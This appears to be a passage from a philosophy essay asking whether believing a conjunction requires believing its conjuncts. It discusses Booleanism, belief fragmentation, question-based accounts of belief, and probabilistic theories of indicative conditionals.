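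Soames can also reply that the negated conditional and the conjunction are different propositions, even though they are logically equivalent. So the Twin Earth case can't show someone who rejects Booleanism that Distribution is false. It is more useful against a Booleanist who is wondering whether to accept Closure, since Closure also implies that the speaker believes the bridge is closed.

### The presentist and the dinosaurs

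Presentists hold that only present things exist. Hall's presentist denies that all dinosaurs are dinosaurs. He could do so if he also thought that "All Fs are Gs" is true only if there are some Fs. Since there are no dinosaurs now (setting birds aside), he would conclude that "All dinosaurs are dinosaurs" is false. Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) describes a similar character, who denies "Every vixen is a vixen" because he thinks there are no vixens.

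On the standard account of "all", the presentist is wrong, and "All dinosaurs are dinosaurs" is a logical truth. Two awkward results follow if we extend Booleanism to the logic of "all" and "some":

- Any claim is logically equivalent to its conjunction with a logical truth. So if the presentist believes anything whatsoever, Distribution implies that he believes that all dinosaurs are dinosaurs, which he sincerely denies.
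- The negation of a logical truth is a contradiction, and a contradiction is logically equivalent to its conjunction with anything. So if he believes that not all dinosaurs are dinosaurs, Distribution implies that he also believes that the moon is made of cheese, and everything else.

Someone could resist the extension of Booleanism by accepting the view for "and", "or" and "not" but not for "all". Another option is Stalnaker's reply, on which the presentist may have no contradictory belief and may simply be wrong about which proposition the sentence expresses. He might really believe that there are no dinosaurs or that the sentence is false.

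### Has the speaker understood the sentence?

One could object that the speakers in all these cases don't understand what they are accepting or denying. Disquotation applies only to competent speakers, so if the objection is right, we can't use it to work out what they believe.

Hall answers that they understand their sentences well enough to express beliefs with them. This is most convincing for the presentist, a fluent speaker who uses "all" correctly in nearly every conversation and arrived at his odd denial through a theory. Philosophers often reach odd views about logical words. Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B", has counterexamples. People who disagreed with him didn't conclude that he had never learned what "if" means.

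A defender of Distribution can insist that nobody understands "and" unless they accept A whenever they accept "A and B". But this stricter standard makes it true by definition that people who understand and accept "A and B" also accept A, so we learn nothing about belief from it. It also covers only sentences containing "and". For a Booleanist, the speaker on Twin Earth believes a conjunction by accepting a sentence that doesn't contain the word, so he could understand "and" perfectly.

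So the objection is strong against Dora and much weaker against the presentist. It would be stronger in general if we could explain what the presentist has failed to understand without simply pointing to the sentence he denies.

### Guises and belief reports

Salmon (1989) gives another reply in *Illogical Belief*, granting that the speakers understand everything. He defends his earlier account of belief, on which people grasp propositions under guises and believe a proposition if they are disposed to agree to it under at least one guise. On this account, Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent is strong because she agrees to that proposition under the guise of "Superman is strong". Her denial of "Clark Kent is strong" shows only that she doesn't agree to it under that guise.

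If Salmon is right, the converse of disquotation is false, and Hall can't conclude that a speaker lacks a belief just because she withholds acceptance from one sentence. She must withhold it from every sentence she understands that expresses the same proposition. We can easily add this condition to some of the cases. Dora, for example, accepts no sentence that expresses the proposition that the bridge is closed, since the "plock" sentence expresses the conjunction.

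The presentist, by contrast, accepts "Either it is raining or it isn't", which on the extended version of Booleanism expresses the same proposition as "All dinosaurs are dinosaurs". So on Salmon's account he believes that all dinosaurs are dinosaurs, and the first of the two awkward results is no longer a counterexample to Distribution. The second result is still a counterexample, because the presentist does not accept under any guise that the moon is made of cheese.

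One could also question disquotation itself. Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears about London in France and accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, doesn't realize that it is the same city, and accepts "London is not pretty". David Lewis held that we can truly say both "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty". But according to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis also held that Pierre believes neither of the propositions that "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" actually express. If Lewis is right, "The presentist believes that not all dinosaurs are dinosaurs" could be true even though the presentist doesn't believe the contradiction that "not all dinosaurs are dinosaurs" expresses.

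Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, discusses a different way belief reports might mislead us. Some recent work in semantics suggests that they are less sensitive to fine differences in how people think of things than they seem. That would help a Booleanist who accepts Closure, because a report could be true even if it sounds wrong.

These replies also weaken the case for Distribution. Much of the principle's appeal comes from how odd it sounds to say that someone believes a conjunction and then ask whether they believe one of the conjuncts. If belief reports are a poor guide to what people believe, that oddness gives little reason to accept Distribution.

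### Being more confident in the whole than in the part

Hall credits Alexander Pruss with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's words. In the blog post *Does belief distribute over conjunction?*, Pruss (2011) starts from the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a conjunction more probable than one of its conjuncts. He adds that if someone can be more confident in a conjunction than in a conjunct, the minimum confidence needed for belief should be able to fall between those two levels of confidence.

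The argument uses the Lockean thesis, that to believe a claim is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. Felix has a credence of 0.82 that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, but only 0.78 that the bridge is closed. He then believes the conjunction but not its first conjunct.

The argument depends on Felix's credences violating the laws of probability. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) sets out a logic in which belief is credence above a threshold and credences obey those laws. It is a theorem of this logic that anyone who believes one claim and knows that it implies another also believes the second. So nobody with coherent credences who knows that "A and B" implies A could be in Felix's position. But Distribution is meant to hold for every possible believer, including those with incoherent credences.

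A better reply is to reject the Lockean thesis. Brian Weatherson (2024) suggests that to believe something is to take it as settled. Felix might have slightly different credences in the two claims and still take both, or neither, as settled. It is harder to imagine him taking it as settled that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running while leaving open whether the bridge is closed, although this view doesn't clearly rule that out.

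Pruss only needs one possible person with credences like Felix's. His argument could therefore work even if people who commit the fallacy don't have the credences their answers suggest. They might be saying which description fits best, for example. If Felix would pay 82 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjunction is true, but no more than 78 cents for the same kind of ticket on the conjunct, it would be hard to explain that as a loose use of the word "probable". If the Lockean thesis is true, I think this is a more serious challenge to Distribution than the cases about unusual speakers. It assumes neither Booleanism nor disquotation, so Soames can't answer it by appealing to structured propositions.

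Pruss gives two more arguments in the same post. In one, a person believes "not p" and, while thinking slowly, hears "p and q" from someone she trusts. She believes it and for a moment doesn't notice the conflict. If nobody can believe p and "not p" at once, she believes "p and q" without believing p. Pruss is inclined to think that people can believe both, in which case a defender of Distribution can say that she briefly believes both.

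The other argument begins with advice from the director of Pruss's mathematics dissertation. An author can skip one obvious step in a proof but not two in a row, because the combined step may not be obvious. It takes two steps to get from "p and (q and r)" to q. If Distribution were true, anyone who believed the whole conjunction would believe the result of each step, and so would believe q, even if the full inference wasn't obvious to them. Pruss concludes that Distribution is false. Someone who holds the ipso facto view will answer that the believer takes no steps, so it doesn't matter how obvious they are. That answer is harder to accept for longer conjunctions. With fifty nested conjuncts, a person may have to work through the sentence to find out that it contains a particular claim, which on the ipso facto view she already believed.

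### Too many conjunctions

Hall's remaining argument applies the mathematician Georg Cantor's reasoning to conjunctions of many propositions. Cantor proved that any collection, finite or infinite, has more subcollections than members. Three propositions, for example, form eight subcollections, counting the empty one and the one that contains all three.

Here is one way to turn this into a problem for Distribution. Take any collection of propositions, and for each proposition p in it, consider the claim that Zeno asserted p. Call the conjunction of all those claims the record of that collection. Now make three assumptions:

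- Every collection of propositions has a record.
- Distribution holds for conjunctions of any size.
- For any collection and any proposition q outside it, someone could believe the record without believing that Zeno asserted q.

So no two collections have the same record. If two collections differ, some proposition q is in only one of them. By Distribution, anyone who believes the record of the collection that contains q believes that Zeno asserted q. But someone could believe the record of the other collection without believing that Zeno asserted q. The two records are therefore different propositions.

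That would give us at least as many propositions as there are collections of propositions, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. We can also derive the contradiction directly. Let R be the collection of all records that are not members of the collections they are records of. If the record of R is in R, then by the definition of R it is not in R. If it is not in R, then it meets the condition for being in R, so it is in R.

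At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. The assumptions don't include Booleanism, so Closure is a problem for defenders of structured propositions as well as for people with coarse-grained views.

A defender of Distribution can reject the third assumption. It gives people great freedom in what they can believe, and similar assumptions lead to contradictions even without Distribution. Suppose that, for any collection of propositions, Zeno could have asserted exactly the propositions in it. Then each collection has its own corresponding proposition, that Zeno asserted exactly its members, and again there are too many propositions. So we already have reason to be suspicious of claims that people could say or believe any combination of things.

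The argument also concerns infinite conjunctions, which no human is likely to believe. Someone could reject Distribution for these and keep it for conjunctions with two conjuncts. That restriction would be odd for anyone who thinks believing a conjunction just is believing its conjuncts, but it would preserve the inference from Ann's sentence.

### Why Distribution seems true

If Distribution is false, Hall needs to explain why nearly everyone finds it obvious. He says that we expect speakers who accept "A and B" to accept A, and that we judge what people believe by what they accept. When we imagine someone who believes a conjunction, we imagine her saying yes to a sentence with "and" in it. We expect her to say yes to the first half too, so we conclude that she believes it.

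This explains why Distribution and Closure seem so different, which would otherwise puzzle a Booleanist. We base our expectations on the sentences a person accepts. We expect a person who accepts "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" to accept "The bridge is closed", but we don't expect Elsa to accept "There is a 7 in the top right cell" as soon as she accepts the rules and clues. It doesn't occur to us that she has accepted a conjunction with that claim as a conjunct, because the sentence she accepted doesn't look like one.

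The explanation weakens the argument from intuition, since we would find Distribution obvious whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that Distribution is false, because defenders of the principle can agree that we have these expectations and say that we have them because Distribution is true.

The analysis of belief reports in *Belief or consequences* (Tancredi and Sharvit, 2022) suggests a different explanation. On this analysis, a report can be true if its content can be inferred from one of the person's underlying beliefs, even if she has no belief with exactly that content. "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" could then be true because "the bridge is closed" is easy to infer from the conjunction she believes. Distribution would seem true because it holds for our reports, whether or not it holds for Ann's underlying beliefs. This explanation needs a limit on which inferences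 count, because the solution to Elsa's puzzle can also be inferred from what she believes, and we don't want to say that she believes it before she has worked it out.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the passenger on the pier, who ticked "yes" for the conjunction and "don't know" for the bridge. If he has an underlying belief in the conjunction, the inferential analysis gives us some reason to say he believes the bridge is closed, despite his second answer. If the inference from whole to part rests on an expectation about what speakers will accept, that expectation simply failed in his case.

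On Hall's view, then, we rely on a fallible rule about speakers when we infer Ann's opinion about the bridge from her yes. How far we can trust the rule depends on the wording of the sentence she accepts as well as on what she believes. Suppose she had instead said yes to "It isn't true that either the bridge isn't closed or the ferry isn't running". That is logically equivalent to her original sentence, and for a Booleanist it expresses the same proposition. But people get confused by sentences like that, so a listener who wanted to know about the bridge would be wise to ask her about it directly.

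## Can a belief be present for one question and absent for another?

So far we have assumed that a person either believes a conjunct or doesn't, whatever she is doing. David Lewis questioned this assumption in his 1982 paper "Logic for Equivocators", using his own former beliefs about Princeton. He had believed three things that can't all be true: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

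Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* extends the example to Lewis's behavior. When someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. He acts like someone with two maps, each internally consistent, who steers by one on the street and the other on the train, rather than like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. It's hard to say how a person who thought that would act.

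Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, or divided into bodies of information that didn't all guide him at once. Stalnaker allowed for the same idea in *Inquiry*, where a person can be in several belief states at the same time and believes a claim if at least one of them entails it. Different states can even be active at the same moment. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a man plays shrewd chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games.

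### Information that is available for some tasks

Fragmentation doesn't require inconsistent beliefs. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't answer.

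If Jack believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. If we say instead that he has no belief until the first question gives him one, we have to explain what about him already made the answer easy. If it was a memory, we need to say which questions bring it back, so we still have to match information to questions.

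Elga and Rayo do this with an "access table", which lists tasks and the information immediately available to the person for each. They compare Jack's memory to a phone book. An ordinary phone book has the same listings as one sorted by number, but only the second lets you quickly look up whose number you have.

Now suppose that Ann read a notice last week about the bridge and the ferry. Her access table might look like this:

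| Question or task | Information available to Ann |
|---|---|
| "Is the bridge closed and the ferry running?" | The bridge is closed and the ferry is running |
| "Is the bridge closed?" | Nothing about the bridge |
| Choosing a route for the drive to work | Nothing about the bridge |

The second row looks odd because its question is just the first half of the one above it. But a longer question can be a better reminder. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, points out that you might remember the capital of Oregon only if someone gives you the letters "Sal". Perhaps the mention of the ferry reminds Ann of the notice.

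Distribution can still hold within each row, for example if the information in each row is a set of possible worlds. But Ann doesn't have the information in the first row when she chooses her route, so she may drive to the bridge.

Whether Ann believes that the bridge is closed depends on the rule we use to get from the rows of the table to what she believes overall. Stalnaker's rule requires a belief to appear in only one row, so she believes both the conjunction and the conjunct. If we required every row, she would believe neither. Distribution holds on both rules for the reason given earlier, and it holds on any other rule that counts the same rows for both claims and never takes a belief away because more rows contain it.

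Elga and Rayo reject the one-row rule. They suggest, as a rough guide, that a person believes something when her table predicts enough of the behavior that ordinary people associate with that belief. Distribution can fail under this guide, because people associate different behavior with different beliefs. Suppose that people associate ten dispositions with believing Ann's conjunction, six about the ferry and four about the bridge, and that "enough" means 60%. If Ann has all six ferry dispositions and one of the bridge dispositions, she has 70% of the dispositions for the conjunction but only 25% of those for "The bridge is closed". By this guide, she believes the conjunction but not that the bridge is closed. Any rule of this kind allows such cases.

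Fragmentation is better at explaining why people fail to combine beliefs than why they fail to infer the parts of a conjunction they already believe. If Ann had learned about the bridge from a notice and about the ferry from a friend, she might never have had both facts available for the same task. But when she has the whole conjunction available, the two facts are already combined.

Elsa's Sudoku puzzle makes the difficulty worse. If fragments are sets of worlds, any fragment that contains the rules and clues also contains the solution. Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar problem about a bad chess player who chooses a losing move. On the fragmentation account, the fragment he used must have lacked either the rules or the position of the pieces, but he considered both. He had the information and failed to work out what followed from it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes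 fragmentation from an account that explains limited access by how people process their representations. The processing account seems to fit Elsa and the chess player better.

### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby thinks that fragments aren't psychologically real. They don't seem to be separate memory systems, because someone could be in Lewis's position within a single system. Psychologists have evidence that memories about animals and memories about tools depend on different systems. But a picture of an octopus can remind someone of what she knows about octopuses without reminding her of what she knows about spiders, even if both memories belong to the animal system. She could be in Lewis's position if she believed that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid.

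A defender of fragments can say that they are only a useful way to model people. The model would then rely on a law such as "If you believe something, you are disposed to act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active." Norby asks what "active" means. If it means that the fragment is guiding your behavior, the law reduces to the claim that you are disposed to act as if something is true when you are disposed to act as if it is true. We could replace "active" with conditions that psychologists have discovered, such as how recently you recalled the memory. But then those conditions explain the behavior, and we no longer need the fragments.

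Norby also considers the weaker claim that if you believe something, you will in some circumstances act as if it were true. Acting that way doesn't distinguish belief from politeness. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I might go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, although I know the tooth isn't gold.

Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by comparing access tables to decision theory, which assigns people degrees of confidence without specifying how their brains store them. A table explains someone's behavior by showing that the behavior fits a pattern. They agree that a table with a separate row for every tiny difference between situations would just be a list of dispositions. So the rows should distinguish enough situations to account for what the person does, but not so many that the description stops being systematic.

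Jack's table passes this test. Its rows are "given a name, find the apartment" and "given an apartment, find the name", so we can predict what he'll do in situations we haven't observed. He should be able to direct a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but not to greet her by name through the door of 23-H.

Ann's table is less impressive as it stands, because it only records three responses. It becomes more useful if we explain them by supposing that she remembers the notice when something reminds her of the ferry. We should then expect her to remember that the bridge is closed if she hears a ferry horn while choosing her route. If she doesn't, our explanation was wrong.

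The rough guide to belief also helps with the gold tooth case, because I go along with the description for one conversation but lack most of the dispositions of someone who believes it. This still leaves open how finely we may divide the rows. Egan calls the search for suitable constraints an urgent open question. One proposal is to make fragments match how the mind actually stores information, but it would have to deal with Norby's octopuses. Another is to rely on the general constraints on how we interpret people.

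### Beliefs as answers to questions

In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) objects to fragmentation for a related reason. If a belief could guide a person only under conditions unrelated to its content, we could rarely learn what people believe from what they do. When we see someone calmly drinking tea, we conclude that she doesn't think it's poisoned. That conclusion would be unjustified if people typically failed to act on their beliefs.

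Hoek therefore uses the content of a belief to explain when it guides action. On this view, which builds on work by Seth Yalcin, a belief is an answer to a particular question. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. A choice raises a question when every complete answer would settle how well each option would turn out. A belief guides the choices that raise the question it answers.

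In one of Hoek's examples, a sphinx asks Tom for an English word that ends in "mt". He can't think of one, but that night he correctly writes "dreamt" in a letter. Tom had an answer to "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" but not to "Which English words end in 'mt'?"

Ann's example had four worlds, one for each combination of the bridge being open or closed and the ferry running or not. The question "Is the bridge closed, and is the ferry running?" puts each world in its own cell. "Is the bridge closed?" groups them into two cells of two worlds each. Hoek says that the smaller question is part of the larger one, and that a person's answer to a question fixes her answers to its parts.

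The argument for this is that a choice that raises the smaller question also raises the larger one. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to drive to the bridge, and all that matters is whether it is closed. A complete answer about the bridge and the ferry would settle that too, so her answer to the larger question guides her choice, and she stays away. In general, she acts just as she would if she believed the bridge was closed. Hoek adds the premise that anyone who has all the dispositions that go with a belief, and has them because of her beliefs, has that belief. It follows that Ann believes the bridge is closed.

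*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024) treats this connection as a requirement of minimal rationality, one that ordinary people mostly meet. Yalcin's account doesn't include this requirement and so, according to Hoek, allows someone to believe "A and B" in answer to the combined question without believing A in answer to its own question. Ann's table is therefore possible on Yalcin's view, but Hoek's view rules out the first two rows together if her yes expresses a belief about the combined question.

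Ann's yes might not express such a belief, though. Suppose a tester reads out "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" and asks whether it is true or false. That question has only two cells, one containing the world where both parts are true and the other containing the remaining three worlds. The bridge is closed in one of those three and open in the other two. So "Is the bridge closed?" isn't part of the true-or-false question, and Hoek's argument doesn't apply. Ann could believe the answer "true" without having an answer to the question about the bridge.

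This wouldn't count against Distribution on Hoek's definitions, because a conjunction has to answer the combined question. But it gives the inferential view a way to define believing a compound as a unit. I find it hard to imagine someone believing Ann's short sentence that way, since understanding it would surely involve thinking about the bridge. It is easier to imagine with a long compound that someone accepts on an expert's word.

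Ann may also be unable to answer a larger question. "Which crossings are closed today?" covers every other bridge and tunnel too, and she may have no view about those. On Hoek's account, she can hesitate over this question even if she would immediately say yes to "Is the bridge closed?" But if she has a view about all the crossings, it must include the bridge.

Hoek cites a 2002 experiment that suggests how much the question can matter. One group of students at the University of Arizona estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit, and another group did the same for Michigan, the state that contains Detroit. The median estimates were 200 for the city and 100 for the state. But because different students answered each question, this doesn't show that any one student had inconsistent beliefs.

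In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek's account still credits people with believing too many of the consequences of their beliefs, and that it ties belief too rigidly to action. Elsa's puzzle shows how the first problem could arise. If Elsa believes the rules and clues in answer to the question "What digit is in each cell?", then she already believes the solution, because "What digit is in the top right cell?" is part of that question. Hoek can reply that the question is too big for her to have answered. There are 9^81 ways to fill the grid with digits (about 2 × 10^77), and nobody can distinguish them all.

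### What to say when someone hesitates over the part

Suppose Ann says yes to the whole sentence and then hesitates over "Is the bridge closed?" We could say that she doesn't believe it is closed, that she believes it but can't access the belief, or that there is no fact about whether she believes it except relative to a particular question.

One test is to give her a reminder that doesn't contain the answer, such as "Think about the notice you read." If she then says that the bridge is closed, she had the information all along. A reminder would not help the passenger on the pier, who ticked "yes" because he could see the ferry moving. He would have to go and look at the bridge.

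We can't tell from the reminder whether Ann already had a separate belief about the bridge, because she might have remembered the conjunction and inferred the conjunct on the spot. Her reaction gives us a little more evidence. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. Slapping your forehead after a mistake like that suggests you already knew better. But people can feel that they knew something all along when they have only just worked it out.

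Ann's behavior in other situations is better evidence. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a man who sincerely says that a bridge is closed but is disposed to set off on his old route and leave no extra time. If Ann avoids the bridge, warns her neighbors and is surprised to see cars on it, her hesitation looks like a failure to retrieve a belief she has. If her yes to the compound claim is the only sign that she has any information about the bridge, it is more natural to say she lacks the belief.

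Her behavior might also be evenly divided, with each question or task bringing out the same response every time. Then I think it makes sense to say that there is no fact about whether she has the belief apart from the question. Elga and Rayo's example of two witnesses to a crime helps show why. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless man, while the other does the reverse. We can tell what each witness will do from a description of which information guides which task, but not from "confused about the beard," which is true of both.

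If beliefs are stored sentences, there is still a fact about what Ann has stored, even if her behavior is evenly divided. We could look for evidence of it by telling her that the notice was wrong about the ferry. If she had stored "The bridge is closed" separately, she could give up the conjunction and keep that belief. If she had stored only the conjunction, she might lose her information about the bridge as well. The test isn't conclusive, because the correction might itself lead her to split the conjunction into its parts.

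## What does accepting a conditional show about its antecedent and consequent?

When Ben says "If the bridge is closed, the ferry is running", he utters the words "the bridge is closed" without claiming that it is. Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, credited this observation to the logician Gottlob Frege and called it the Frege point. A sentence can express the same thing whether or not it is asserted. Someone who asserts a conditional puts its antecedent and consequent forward for consideration without asserting either. Geach had already made the point in a 1960 essay, as Duarte d'Almeida (2016) notes in *Geach and Ascriptivism*.

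Suppose Ben accepts that if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running. He sees the barrier and concludes by modus ponens that the ferry is running. His reasoning works only if "the bridge is closed" means the same after "if" as it does by itself. Gilbert Ryle had objected that a statement can't occur both by itself and after "if", so what follows "if" isn't a statement. Geach thought the word "statement" caused the trouble, because it suggests that somebody is stating something.

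A speaker can also use a conjunction without asserting it. Someone who says "If the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, the harbor will be crowded" asserts neither conjunct. So Ann's yes is evidence of what she believes about the bridge partly because her conjunction stands alone, not in an "if" clause.

With a few phrases, a speaker asserts what follows them even inside an "if" clause. Someone who says "If Jim is aware of the fact that the bridge is closed, he'll take the ferry" asserts that the bridge is closed. Geach thought "know" does not have this effect. In 1916, a person with no idea whether Wittgenstein was alive could have said "If Russell knows that Wittgenstein is dead, then Wittgenstein is dead".

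The Frege point is about assertion, so it doesn't settle whether believing a conditional requires some attitude to its parts. We need an account of what Ben believes to settle that.

### Three accounts of "if"

On the textbook account, Ben's sentence is a material conditional, which rules out only the case where the bridge is closed and the ferry is idle. The main argument for this account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), is that ruling out a true antecedent with a false consequent seems to be enough for accepting a conditional. For example, someone who knows only that at least one of two balls, x and y, is red can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. Similarly, if Ben knows only that the bridge is never closed while the ferry is idle, he seems to know enough to accept his sentence.

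A second account starts with how people decide whether to accept a conditional. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that two people who argue about "If p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. Ben supposes that the bridge is closed, keeps as many of his other beliefs as the supposition allows, and asks whether the ferry is running.

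Ernest Adams turned the test into a claim about probabilities. According to Adams's thesis, a conditional is acceptable to the degree that its consequent is probable given its antecedent:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not 0

Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is closed, split into 0.4 for "closed and running" and 0.1 for "closed and idle". His conditional credence in "running" given "closed" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. He ignores the cases where the bridge is open.

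People can judge a conditional without first working out the probabilities in the formula. Dorothy Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, points out that she can be confident that public spending will rise if the Labour Party wins, without having thought about how likely Labour is to win. It would also be absurd if people had to estimate how likely they were to do something before they could consider what would happen if they did it.

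A person can have an attitude to a conditional without having formed one to its antecedent. This counts against the compositional view, on which an attitude to a compound is built from attitudes to its parts. Even if she has credences in both parts, they don't determine her conditional credence. Suppose two people each give 0.5 to the bridge being closed and 0.5 to the ferry running. One is certain that the ferry runs only when the bridge is closed, and the other is certain that it runs only when the bridge is open. The first person's credence that the ferry runs, given that the bridge is closed, is 1, and the second person's is 0.

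In 1968, Robert Stalnaker tried to find truth conditions that fit the Ramsey test. On his account, Ben's sentence is true if the ferry is running in the nearest possible world where the bridge is closed, meaning the one that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. If the bridge is in fact closed, the nearest such world is the actual one. For conditionals like Ben's, Stalnaker adds that if the speakers have left open any possibilities where the antecedent is true, the nearest world must be one of them.

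On all three accounts, Ben can accept his sentence while thinking the bridge is open. But people normally use this form of conditional only when they haven't ruled out the antecedent. Someone who thinks she knows a carpet isn't red will instead say "If it had been red, it would have matched the curtains". So if Ben says "If the bridge is closed", we can usually infer that he thinks it might be, unless he is humoring someone less sure than he is.

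We can also usually infer that Ben isn't certain the bridge is closed, since otherwise he would have had little reason to say "if". This inference is safe only if he volunteers the sentence. If he is certain of both parts and is asked on a questionnaire whether he accepts the sentence, he should say yes, because he can hardly doubt that the ferry is running if the bridge is closed.

### How much the probabilities allow

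Suppose Ben has a credence of only 0.1 that the bridge is closed, but a credence of 0.9 that the ferry is running if it is. His credences then divide up as follows:

- Closed and running: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Closed and idle: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Open: 0.9

None of this settles what he thinks the ferry does when the bridge is open. If he is certain that it never runs then, his credence that the ferry is running is 0.09. If he is certain that it always runs then, his credence is 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99. So he can accept the conditional with great confidence and have almost any opinion about the ferry. In general:

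P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A)

The gap between the two limits is P(not A), so the less likely someone thinks the antecedent is, the less we can infer from her conditional credence about her credence in the consequent. The last column of this table gives the credence she should have in the material conditional, which is 1 minus her credence that A is true and B is false.

| Credence in A | Credence in B, supposing A | Possible credences in B | Credence in the material conditional |
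|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.91 |

The conditional credence by itself allows any credence in the antecedent above 0. But combined with the person's credence in the consequent, it sets an upper limit, because P(A) can't be greater than P(B) / P(B|A). If Ben keeps his conditional credence of 0.9 but hears no engines and lowers his credence that the ferry is running to 0.18, his credence that the bridge is closed can't be greater than 0.2.

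The last row of the table shows how far the accounts can diverge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she'll decline if she gets one. On Adams's thesis, their credence in "If Sue gets an offer, she'll decline" should be 0.1. Read as a material conditional, the sentence is true if Sue gets no offer or if she gets one and declines, so their credence should be 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91.

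Stalnaker's account can have the same problem. Suppose you are about to pick one of 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The conditional "if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm" seems 10% likely, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But if you pick a 10 cm straw, the most similar world in which your straw is over 10 cm is presumably one where it is 11 cm. The conditional would then be true for all 90 of those straws as well as for the 11 cm one, which makes it 91% likely.

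### Is there a proposition that Ben believes?

If a conditional expresses a proposition, a person's confidence in the conditional should be her confidence that the proposition is true. A proposition A→B whose probability always equals P(B|A) would therefore be convenient, but David Lewis proved in his 1976 paper *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* that there isn't one. According to Schwarz, Lewis had himself suggested equating these probabilities in an abandoned textbook of 1969.

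In outline, suppose that the equation holds for a person's credences whatever she learns, and that she gives some credence to A being true with B and some to A being true without B. By the ordinary laws of probability:

P(A→B) = P(A→B|B) × P(B) + P(A→B|not B) × P(not B)

1. If she learned B, she would be certain of B on the supposition that A. By the equation, she would then be certain of A→B. So P(A→B|B) = 1.
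2. If she learned "not B", her credence in B on the supposition that A would be 0. So P(A→B|not B) = 0.
3. Therefore P(A→B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

But we assumed that P(A→B) = P(B|A), so P(B|A) = P(B). This means that learning the bridge was closed could never change anyone's confidence that the ferry was running. Lewis called this a triviality result because people can avoid the conclusion only if their credences are so simple that they never give positive probability to more than two incompatible propositions. Ben already gives positive probability to three: the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, the bridge is closed and the ferry is idle, and the bridge is open.

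The proof requires the equation to hold both for a person's current credences and for those she would have after learning something. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that arguments like this rely on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on credences rationally required. If he is right, they don't give us a good reason to reject Adams's thesis.

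Edgington accepts the thesis and concludes that conditionals don't express propositions. Her argument relies on two judgements that most people would make:

- If Ben is certain that the bridge isn't closed with the ferry idle, but isn't certain that the bridge is open, he should be certain that if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running.
- If Ben thinks the bridge is probably open, he can still think it unlikely that if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running.

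Any proposition that we might identify with the conditional conflicts with one of the two judgements. If it is true whenever the material conditional is true, then it is true whenever the bridge is open, so Ben can't think it unlikely if he thinks the bridge is probably open. This conflicts with the second judgement. If it can be false when the material conditional is true, then ruling out "closed and idle" isn't enough to make Ben certain of it, which conflicts with the first.

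On Edgington's view, Ben supposes one proposition and makes a judgement about the other under that supposition. The two don't combine into a third proposition that he believes. If she is right, it is misleading to ask whether Ben's belief in the whole includes belief in its parts, because the sentence he accepts expresses a conditional attitude.

Stalnaker can reply that what a conditional expresses depends on which possibilities the speakers have left open. Once Ben rules out "closed and idle", his sentence expresses a new proposition, which he can be certain of. *Indicative Conditionals in Context* (2008) defends this feature of Stalnaker's account and concludes that Edgington's argument doesn't work against it. Edgington finds it more natural to say that Ben has changed his attitude to the same conditional thought. The reply also doesn't cover cases where Ben rules nothing out. If he becomes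 95% certain that A or B is true while remaining 50% certain of A, he should be 90% certain that if A is false, B is true, even though every combination of truth values for A and B is still possible for him.

In 2012, Richard Bradley proposed a compromise that represents a conditional by pairs of worlds. Each pair consists of the actual world and the world that would be actual if the antecedent were true. Conditionals can then be true or false, and they get the probabilities that Adams's thesis requires, but they aren't ordinary propositions. On this proposal, Ben does believe something, though he still needn't believe either part of his sentence.

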